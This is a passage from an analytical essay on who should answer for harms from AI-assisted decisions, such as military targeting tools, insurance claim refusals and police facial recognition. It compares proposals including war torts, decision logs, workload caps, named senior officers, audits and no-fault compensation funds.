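Scharf and Bazzy think courts can close the gap by adapting existing law. They would treat a targeting tool as a "digital subordinate", so that commanders would have to test it, monitor it and step in when it goes wrong, as they must train and supervise soldiers. Commanders could be criminally liable if they should have known that the tool was producing unlawful targets. "Commander" would include developers, procurement officers and others with authority over some part of the system.

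This usefully describes what a careful commander ought to do, but it has a serious problem as criminal law. Command responsibility punishes people for failing to control someone else's crime, and if the tool cannot commit a crime, calling it a subordinate does not create one. Many developers also lack the effective control over events that the doctrine normally requires.

Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is accessory liability, with the tool as a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014. Katanga had supplied weapons to the attackers of the village of Bogoro but had not carried out the attack himself. Scharf and Bazzy compare him to people who build or deploy a tool that they know carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm. But Katanga knew that the group he helped intended to commit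 crimes, whereas nobody in the shelter case intended one. The comparison works better for commanders who keep sending target lists to officers they know approve unlawful targets.

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict criminal liability, which would convict people without proof of fault. They argue that a conviction for a war crime expresses moral blame and so requires a guilty mind. They add that strict liability would need new treaties, which states are reluctant to sign, and that negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions. The first objection is persuasive, but they sometimes base their own test on what people "should have known" instead of what they knew, which would make criminals of people who were merely careless.

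Rebecca Crootof, a co-author of *Humans in the Loop*, opposes extending command responsibility to cover negligence. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (2024), she argues that doing so would damage the standing of international criminal law and would still not cover many unintended deaths.

### War torts

Crootof's alternative is to make states pay. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, without treating it as a crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) coined the term "war torts" for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons. A state would be responsible for these violations even if nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly.

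In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) observes that no one is liable for lawful acts of war that unintentionally harm civilians, and extends the proposal to cover that harm. In the shelter case, the families would have to show a serious violation under the 2016 definition, but the broader version would let them bring a claim even if the strike was lawful.

*Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) discusses how a system for compensating victims of war might work, including how serious the harm must be, what standard of liability should apply and which defences a state could raise. Crootof wants a lasting system because states now create separate institutions for particular crises, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, and these help only some victims.

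War torts would avoid much of the argument over AI. The families at Minab would need to show that an American strike had harmed them, but they would not need to find out whether Maven recommended the school or whether the officer should have noticed an old photograph. The United States, which has the records and controls the procedures, would have a financial reason to find out what went wrong.

War torts would not convict anyone, so the objection that strict liability convicts people without fault does not apply. The objection about treaties still applies, because the states that carry out the most strikes would owe the most and so have the least reason to join. A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary cost of war. As in Michigan, taxpayers would provide the money, and the officials who made the bad decisions might lose nothing. Crootof therefore intends war torts to supplement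 criminal law and state responsibility.

Compensation is part of what Crootof calls back-end accountability, which begins after the harm. Front-end accountability means getting the people who design a system to consider what errors it is likely to make, how it might be misused and who will bear the risks, and to feel morally accountable for their choices. Crootof was working on this at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a DARPA project on urban reconnaissance, ethics advisers recommended making the system more transparent and its interface less likely to bias the user. The engineers welcomed the advice as good design, and the changes gave operators more information and more options.

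That could help a reviewer more than any later trial. But Crootof also says that the agency's staff do not and should not face legal liability for their design choices. No outside forum can impose consequences on a designer who ignores the advice, so front-end accountability is closer to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility than to accountability in Bovens's sense.

### Did AI create the gap?

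Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists when humans fight without them. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan. If either is roughly right, there were already a great many deaths for which no one was criminally responsible.

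Bo agrees that the gap is old but denies that it is inevitable. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can believe that someone else is to blame. The analyst feels pushed into an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander trusts it. Using AI also involves the people who label the data, write the target profiles and test the software. Bo reported that, as of May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because prosecutions for unlawful attacks are rare anyway.

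In reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) accepts that Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel is concerning, but argues that whether such tools help or hinder soldiers is an empirical question. If a tool's recommendations are accurate, an officer who distrusts them may cause more harm than one who follows them. The break-even formula for reviewers supports this point.

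Heller is right that AI did not create the gap in responsibility. The law excused honest mistakes long before armies used software to find targets. But his test compares a machine with a soldier in the same situation, so it leaves out how many attacks the machine makes possible. Scharf and Bazzy report that Gospel raised the number of new targets from tens a year to hundreds a day. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes without such a tool and 15% hit the wrong target, which makes 150 mistakes. With the tool, it carries out 10,000 strikes and 5% hit the wrong target, which makes 500. The error rate has fallen by two thirds, but there are more than three times as many mistaken strikes that no one answers for.

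Heller could reply that faster strikes might shorten a war and save lives overall. The war in Iran offers little support for that so far. It was still going on nearly nine months after it began, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

It is not clear that error rates have fallen either. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that the tool reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, since the United States also greatly expanded its air campaign there from 2017. But Heller himself says that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon performs at least as well as soldiers. If targeting tools must meet the same standard, Israel and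 the United States do not appear to have published the figures needed to show that theirs do.

AI can also widen the gap by making good faith easier to claim. The officer in the shelter case could cite the tool's recommendation as an explanation, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer did not believe it. Without the tool, the officer would have had to explain what evidence pointed to a weapons store.

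The same software could narrow the gap if it recorded which images it used, what it recommended, who approved the strike and how long they took. Investigators have rarely had such a precise account of how people chose a target. That record would help the families at Minab only if someone outside the chain of command could read it, and the Pentagon has not even published its own review.

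## Which mechanisms could secure responsibility?

An organisation that makes a serious mistake usually holds most of the information about what happened and has little reason to share it. The Pentagon's unpublished review of the Minab strike is an extreme example, and Cigna's internal timing records are a more ordinary one. Most scholars who propose remedies therefore focus on what the organisation must do before a reviewer signs anything and what it must disclose or pay afterwards.

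### Declaring what the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which of the nine roles a reviewer should play, to fit the rule to its setting, and to regulate the whole system of people and machines. A legislature that cannot agree on a role could require the company that designs or uses the tool to declare one. Few companies would admit that a reviewer is there to absorb blame, so Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter oversight for companies that defend their declaration well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that refuse to declare a role or misdescribe it.

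A declaration could matter a lot in court, as the promise of a human decision has in the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth. If the insurer in the stroke case had to declare that its physicians correct the tool's errors, every patient could cite a similar promise, and a judge could compare it with the four-minute schedule.

The setting affects which of a reviewer's roles matter. A person who approves shooting down an incoming missile is there mainly for accuracy and safety, since the target has no dignity to respect. Crootof and colleagues think a human judge might be worth keeping in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. The reviewer's position matters too, since someone who has absorbed a company's way of thinking is unlikely to change decisions that suit the company.

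### Trains, reactors and medical devices

American regulators already write rules for whole systems of people and machines where failures can kill. For equipment that stops a train automatically to prevent an accident, the Federal Railroad Administration requires designers to allow for operators' imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. Designers must also limit displays to seven colours, keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give a warning before the operator needs to act, and show what the automation has done and why.

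Railroad companies must also log hazards and record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that someone can later compare those assumptions with experience. This is probably the rule most worth applying to the insurer, which would have to record its assumption that a physician can spot a missing therapist's note in four minutes, and then test it.

Since the accident at Three Mile Island, certain applicants for reactor permits have had to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that their control rooms reflect current research on how people use equipment, and to have a programme for improving emergency procedures and operator training. The commission's design guidelines run to 563 pages. The FDA is less prescriptive about medical devices. It requires makers of some devices to test whether the intended users can operate them, but leaves most design choices open, probably because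 users and settings vary so much.

Training has to teach the right amount of trust, which is harder than teaching suspicion. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain distrusted a new navigation system that kept failing, so he often ran it in a backup manual mode. This switched off built-in safeguards and made the ship's later collision possible. How the work is organised also matters. Railroad rules address fatigue, and Crootof and colleagues point out that employers choose the reviewers, set their workloads and often leave them to settle conflicts between safety and cost.

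In their view, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act fell short because it divided duties between the makers and users of a system and left nobody responsible for the combination. The final act gives deployers more duties but keeps the division.

Rules as detailed as the railroads' are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that the cost may be harder to justify where mistakes do not threaten lives. They also say more about the rules than about their results. Wrong insurance refusals are harder for a regulator to count than train crashes, because someone has to reopen the files to find them.

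### A rule for police facial recognition

To show how their method works, Crootof and colleagues imagine a regulator who wants to prevent wrongful arrests by adding a person to police facial recognition. They do not claim that this is the best way to regulate the technology.

The regulator first chooses the human reviewer's role. In this case, the reviewer's job is to catch wrong matches, including the extra errors the software makes with women and people of color. A regulator who mainly wanted to slow police surveillance would need a different rule.

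The regulator must next consider the setting. Constitutional rules on searches and due process already apply, and a reviewer's presence might change how courts apply them. Crootof and colleagues also doubt that a reviewer would make the police more accountable or reduce the surveillance of Black communities, and adding one could amount to "ethics washing".

The regulator would then write rules for the whole system. Police could buy software only if it meets a minimum standard of accuracy and has been tested with people trying to correct it. The regulator would also set the reviewers' training, decide whether they may be outside contractors, and determine how secure their jobs are if they report problems. Tests and audits before and during use would show how well the system performs.

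These rules would have given Robert Williams only limited protection, because even a well-trained detective with a secure job can mistake a lookalike for the suspect. The proposal would be stronger if it also required independent evidence before an arrest, as Detroit's settlement now does.

### Should the agency use the tool at all?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) opposes letting the Detroit police use facial recognition under any form of review. After Williams's arrest, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to put such a system into use, Green considers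 them more responsible than the officers.

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the quality of a score that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green replies that a score which can't alter any decision is useless, and that the court should have examined the score's quality instead of relying on judges' discretion.

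The first criticism now looks too sweeping. Child protection teams and law students have since done well with AI tools, though we know this only because researchers measured the results. The second criticism would hold even if reviewers caught every error, because their success would make it harder to argue that the police should not have the software at all.

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify using the tool in a written report. It may not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, however accurate. Whether it may use any other tool depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

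| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the tool only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If an agency wants people to work with the tool, it must show that they can oversee the tool. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public first, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would track how often staff override the tool and whether those overrides differ by race.

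In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and needs approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments, as they do for new regulations. Green offers these as workable procedures but does not show that they prevent errors.

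If the insurer had to follow this process, its tool would be in the top right of the table. Deciding whether a stroke patient needs more rehabilitation takes judgment, and nobody has measured the tool's accuracy, so physicians would have to decide without it. A tool that only approved clear-cut requests might qualify to work alone.

The agency would have to pay for the experiments, and any delay in adopting a good tool would harm the public. The process is also biased against the tool, because it requires evidence that the tool works well but no such evidence about the officials who already make the decisions. If those officials are inconsistent or prejudiced, keeping out a good tool does harm. Experiments on members of the public could give misleading results, because automation bias seems weaker among experts working in their own field.

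### Washington's version

Federal agencies in the United States already follow something like Green's first stage. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The practices apply even when a person reviews the output. The agency must test the tool, assess its likely effects and compare its benefits with those of the existing process. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must review that assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance, and must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply.

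This falls short of Green's proposal in two ways. Agencies must train a tool's operators but need not show that they catch its errors, and the public can submit feedback but cannot block the tool. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements, although the agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the memorandum gives agencies more discretion than the guidance it replaced, which makes consistent implementation harder. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it probably would not reach a targeting tool like Maven.

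### Logs, caseloads and overrides

A decision log could show what the tool recommended, which documents the reviewer opened, and how long the reviewer took. Software can record most of this cheaply, so the deployer's main cost may be lawsuits prompted by an accurate record. In the stroke case, a log would show that the physician never opened the file and that almost none of the colleagues on the same schedule opened theirs, which would suggest that the manager was responsible.

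Reviewers who know that someone counts the files they open may open files without reading them. Logs also become harder to interpret as people work more closely with a tool. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes a person who can only stop the machine, a person who makes one choice at the end, and a person who works back and forth with it. The paper favours the last arrangement for safety, but argues that any arrangement trades off explaining the system against attributing responsibility for its results. Logs have helped investigators, as they did after the Uber crash in Tempe, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether they make reviewers more careful.

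Workload limits address the shortage of time directly. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) proposes daily caps on cases, a ban on approving cases in batches, and compulsory rotation between types of task. The ban on batches would prohibit the bulk refusals that former Cigna staff described.

The deployer pays for the extra staff and probably passes some of the cost on to customers. Suppose 20 of the physician's 120 daily refusals need half an hour each and the other 100 need four minutes each. Proper review would take nearly 17 hours, so the insurer would need slightly more than two physicians instead of one. A flat cap of 16 cases a day, which is as many complicated files as one person can read, would require eight physicians. Caseload limits should therefore depend on how complicated the cases are.

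Naito argues for limits on theoretical grounds and reports no trial of them. Naito assumes that the tool's output will keep growing beyond what people can check. That may be true of computer code or reports, but the number of stroke patients does not depend on how fast the tool works. A limit also doesn't ensure that a physician will use the extra time to open the file.

Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the tool. Crootof and colleagues describe NarxCare, an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult such an algorithm before they supply controlled drugs. NarxCare's maker insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A rule could forbid employers from punishing honest overrides, or from requiring written reasons when reviewers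 disagree with the tool but not when they agree.

Employers would lose some control over their staff, and the rule could shield reviewers whose overrides are careless or prejudiced. An employer could limit that risk by having someone check a sample of each reviewer's decisions, including those that followed the tool. Pressure can also be too subtle to prohibit, as when a manager quietly prefers people who finish early. There seems to be no study of whether such protection leads reviewers to catch more errors.

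### A named senior officer

Britain has tried making one senior person answerable for each part of a bank's business. The government introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis, to uphold "individual accountability", as *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains. Regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

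The most useful case is the bank TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018, which did not involve AI. An outside supplier ran the system, and the move went badly wrong. The Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the supplier properly. TSB itself paid a fine of £48.65 million. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the failures affected 5.2 million customers and that TSB paid £32.7 million in redress.

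An insurer that buys a tool and never measures its accuracy is in a similar position. A comparable rule would let a regulator penalise the executive who should have supervised the developer, without blaming the physician. But Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's. The law firm Macfarlanes knew of no earlier fine for an individual's conduct under the regime, which had begun about seven years before. Penalties this rare may still make managers careful, but the TSB case does not show that they do.

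How the regime applies to AI is still unsettled. Linklaters reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority for guidance on this by the end of the year. According to Regulation Tomorrow, an official from the authority told the committee that senior managers should show they understood and controlled the risks in their areas, and that this does not require a new post. Addleshaw Goddard says the authority has promised examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules. Those examples will need to show what counts as a reasonable step when a manager buys a tool that even its supplier cannot fully explain.

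### Audits, incident reports and appeals

Someone other than the reviewer has to measure how often the tool and the reviewer are wrong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, another watches for patterns across many cases, and a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. The insurer's physician works only in the first layer and could not tell from one patient's fall that the summaries generally leave out therapists' notes.

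An independent audit could estimate the insurer's rate of wrong refusals fairly cheaply. Outside physicians could reread the full files of 400 randomly chosen refusals in 200 hours, at half an hour each. If they found 20 wrong refusals, the insurer would know that its error rate was about 5%, give or take two percentage points. Audits have exposed bad tools, including the Epic Sepsis Model and Michigan's MIDAS, though only after hospitals and the state had relied on them. An auditor who depends on the insurer for future work may go easy on it, and even an honest audit helps only if someone has the power to suspend the tool.

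Incident reports can reveal a flaw sooner, because each deployer sees only its own cases while the developer or a regulator can compare reports from many deployers. To report an incident, a deployer must do the paperwork and risk its reputation. Reporting also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and a patient who wrongly loses care may blame bad luck. Reviewers may keep quiet about mistakes if a report could get them fired. Nobody appears to have measured whether incident reporting reduces errors in AI-assisted decisions.

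Appeals uncover some mistakes that nobody else notices. They work best when a second decision-maker starts from the original evidence and does not answer to the first one's employer. Nick van Terheyden, for example, won only when his dispute with Cigna reached an outside reviewer. Many appeals succeed, but patients bear the effort and delay, and few appeal.

An insurer could learn more from the appeals it loses by treating each reversed refusal as an incident and reporting it to the physician, the manager and the developer. The physician would get feedback that the job now lacks, and the developer might notice how often a therapist's note had gone missing.

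### Insurance, legal persons and compensation funds

In an April 2026 UVA Today Q&A, the University of Virginia philosopher David Danks warns against solving the problem by always insisting on an accountable human. He gives the example of a radiologist who must sign off on every AI diagnosis without time to question it. This settles who is accountable, he says, "but only by making humans the perpetual scapegoats".

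Danks would put more of the responsibility on the companies that build AI systems, for example through product liability law. A company that does not want the liability could negotiate with its customers over who bears it. Danks adds that AI systems increasingly act in surprising ways without direct prompting, so they may need some form of legal personhood. An AI system could then carry insurance or own property, and a victim could claim against either.

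Product liability is the most promising of these ideas for decision support tools. Contracts are riskier because the stroke patient has no part in negotiations between the developer and the insurer.

Legal personhood for AI is more contentious. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports critics' fear that it would shield developers and deployers from blame. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that victims could also win cases against AI systems that own nothing and so cannot pay, though it mentions compulsory insurance as a possible safeguard. Danks's version of personhood, with insurance or seizable property, partly addresses this problem.

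*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a related idea, in which AI agents operate through corporations whose owners risk only the value of their stake. It argues that existing law would often make owners liable for more than their stake when they could have prevented the harm, and that holding them liable for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing. But an owner who cannot prevent a particular mistake can still decide whether to use the system, and liability affects that choice. A tool that only makes recommendations also doesn't need to be a legal person. The law could instead require its developer or deployer to carry insurance.

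A compensation fund would pay victims regardless of who was at fault. This is attractive because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes, harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and many parties share responsibility. Crootof's war torts rest on similar reasoning. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. The United States runs a smaller scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. No country appears to have a fund specifically for harm from AI-assisted decisions.

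Such a fund need not be expensive. In the earlier dosing example, the repaired tool still injures one patient per 100,000 recommendations, causing a loss of $100,000. A levy of $1 per recommendation would cover that loss, but not the fund's running costs. The unrepaired tool, which injures ten patients per 100,000 recommendations, would need a levy of about $10. Basing each developer's levy on its own record gives it a reason to fix the flaw, whereas charging every developer the same rate makes careful companies subsidise careless ones.

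In New Zealand, the stroke patient's fall would count as an accident. The patient could get treatment and support for the broken hip without proving anything about the refusal. But nobody handling the claim would need to find out about the missing note, and the insurer could go on refusing other patients in the same way.

### Four aims compared

The table shows what each mechanism could do if an organisation or a legislature set it up well.

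| Mechanism | Preventing errors | Compensating victims | Explaining decisions | Placing blame fairly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and public review before use | Yes, if the tests include the staff | No | Explains why the agency uses the tool, not the single decision | Points to those who chose the tool |
| Decision log | Perhaps, by showing patterns | Helps victims prove a claim | Yes, if victims can read it | Shows what each person saw and did |
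| Workload limits | Probably | No | Gives reviewers time to understand the case | Makes it fairer to blame the reviewer |
| Protection for overrides | Probably | No | No | Removes one excuse for following a bad recommendation |
| Named senior officer | Perhaps | Not directly | Gives victims someone to question | Yes, if the officer has real control |
| Independent audit | Yes, if someone acts on it | Helps victims prove a flaw | Explains patterns, not single decisions | Separates a bad tool from a bad reviewer |
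| Incident reporting | Perhaps | No | Partly | Shows who knew about a flaw |
| Appeal | Corrects errors that people challenge | Restores what the decision denied | Yes, if the second decision-maker gives reasons | Rarely |
| No-fault compensation | Only if the levy reflects the record | Yes | No | No |

Most of the mechanisms do little for victims directly. The fund helps them most, but it doesn't meet the other aims of responsibility. Logs and audits are relatively cheap and make several of the other mechanisms work better. They provide evidence for an appeal panel and records that a fund needs to set its levies. They also show a tool's error rate, without which a senior officer can hardly supervise it.

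### Can individuals hide behind the institution?

One objection is that moving responsibility to institutions lets individuals escape it. Thompson had a similar worry about blaming only the organisation, and in Michigan taxpayers funded the settlement while the officials paid nothing.

This is a good objection to relying on payments alone, but the organisation can pay while particular people are also held responsible for what they did. That is roughly what happened at TSB. The bank compensated its customers, and Abarca paid a personal fine for his failure.

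Green's process would also make it harder for leaders to avoid responsibility. Because an agency must justify a tool before anyone uses it, an inquiry can start with the people who justified it instead of the person who approved the final decision. Green does not excuse reviewers altogether. How accountable they are should depend on whether the agency should have been using the tool at all, and on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to oversee it.

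A named officer can become a scapegoat too, if a company gives the title to someone who has no power to slow the work down or suspend the tool. The British test offers some protection, because it depends on the steps the manager could reasonably have taken. Under a similar rule, the insurer's medical director would answer for never measuring the tool's accuracy, and the manager for a pace that left no time to read the files. The physician would answer for not opening a file only if they had enough time to read it and knew that the summaries left out therapists' notes.
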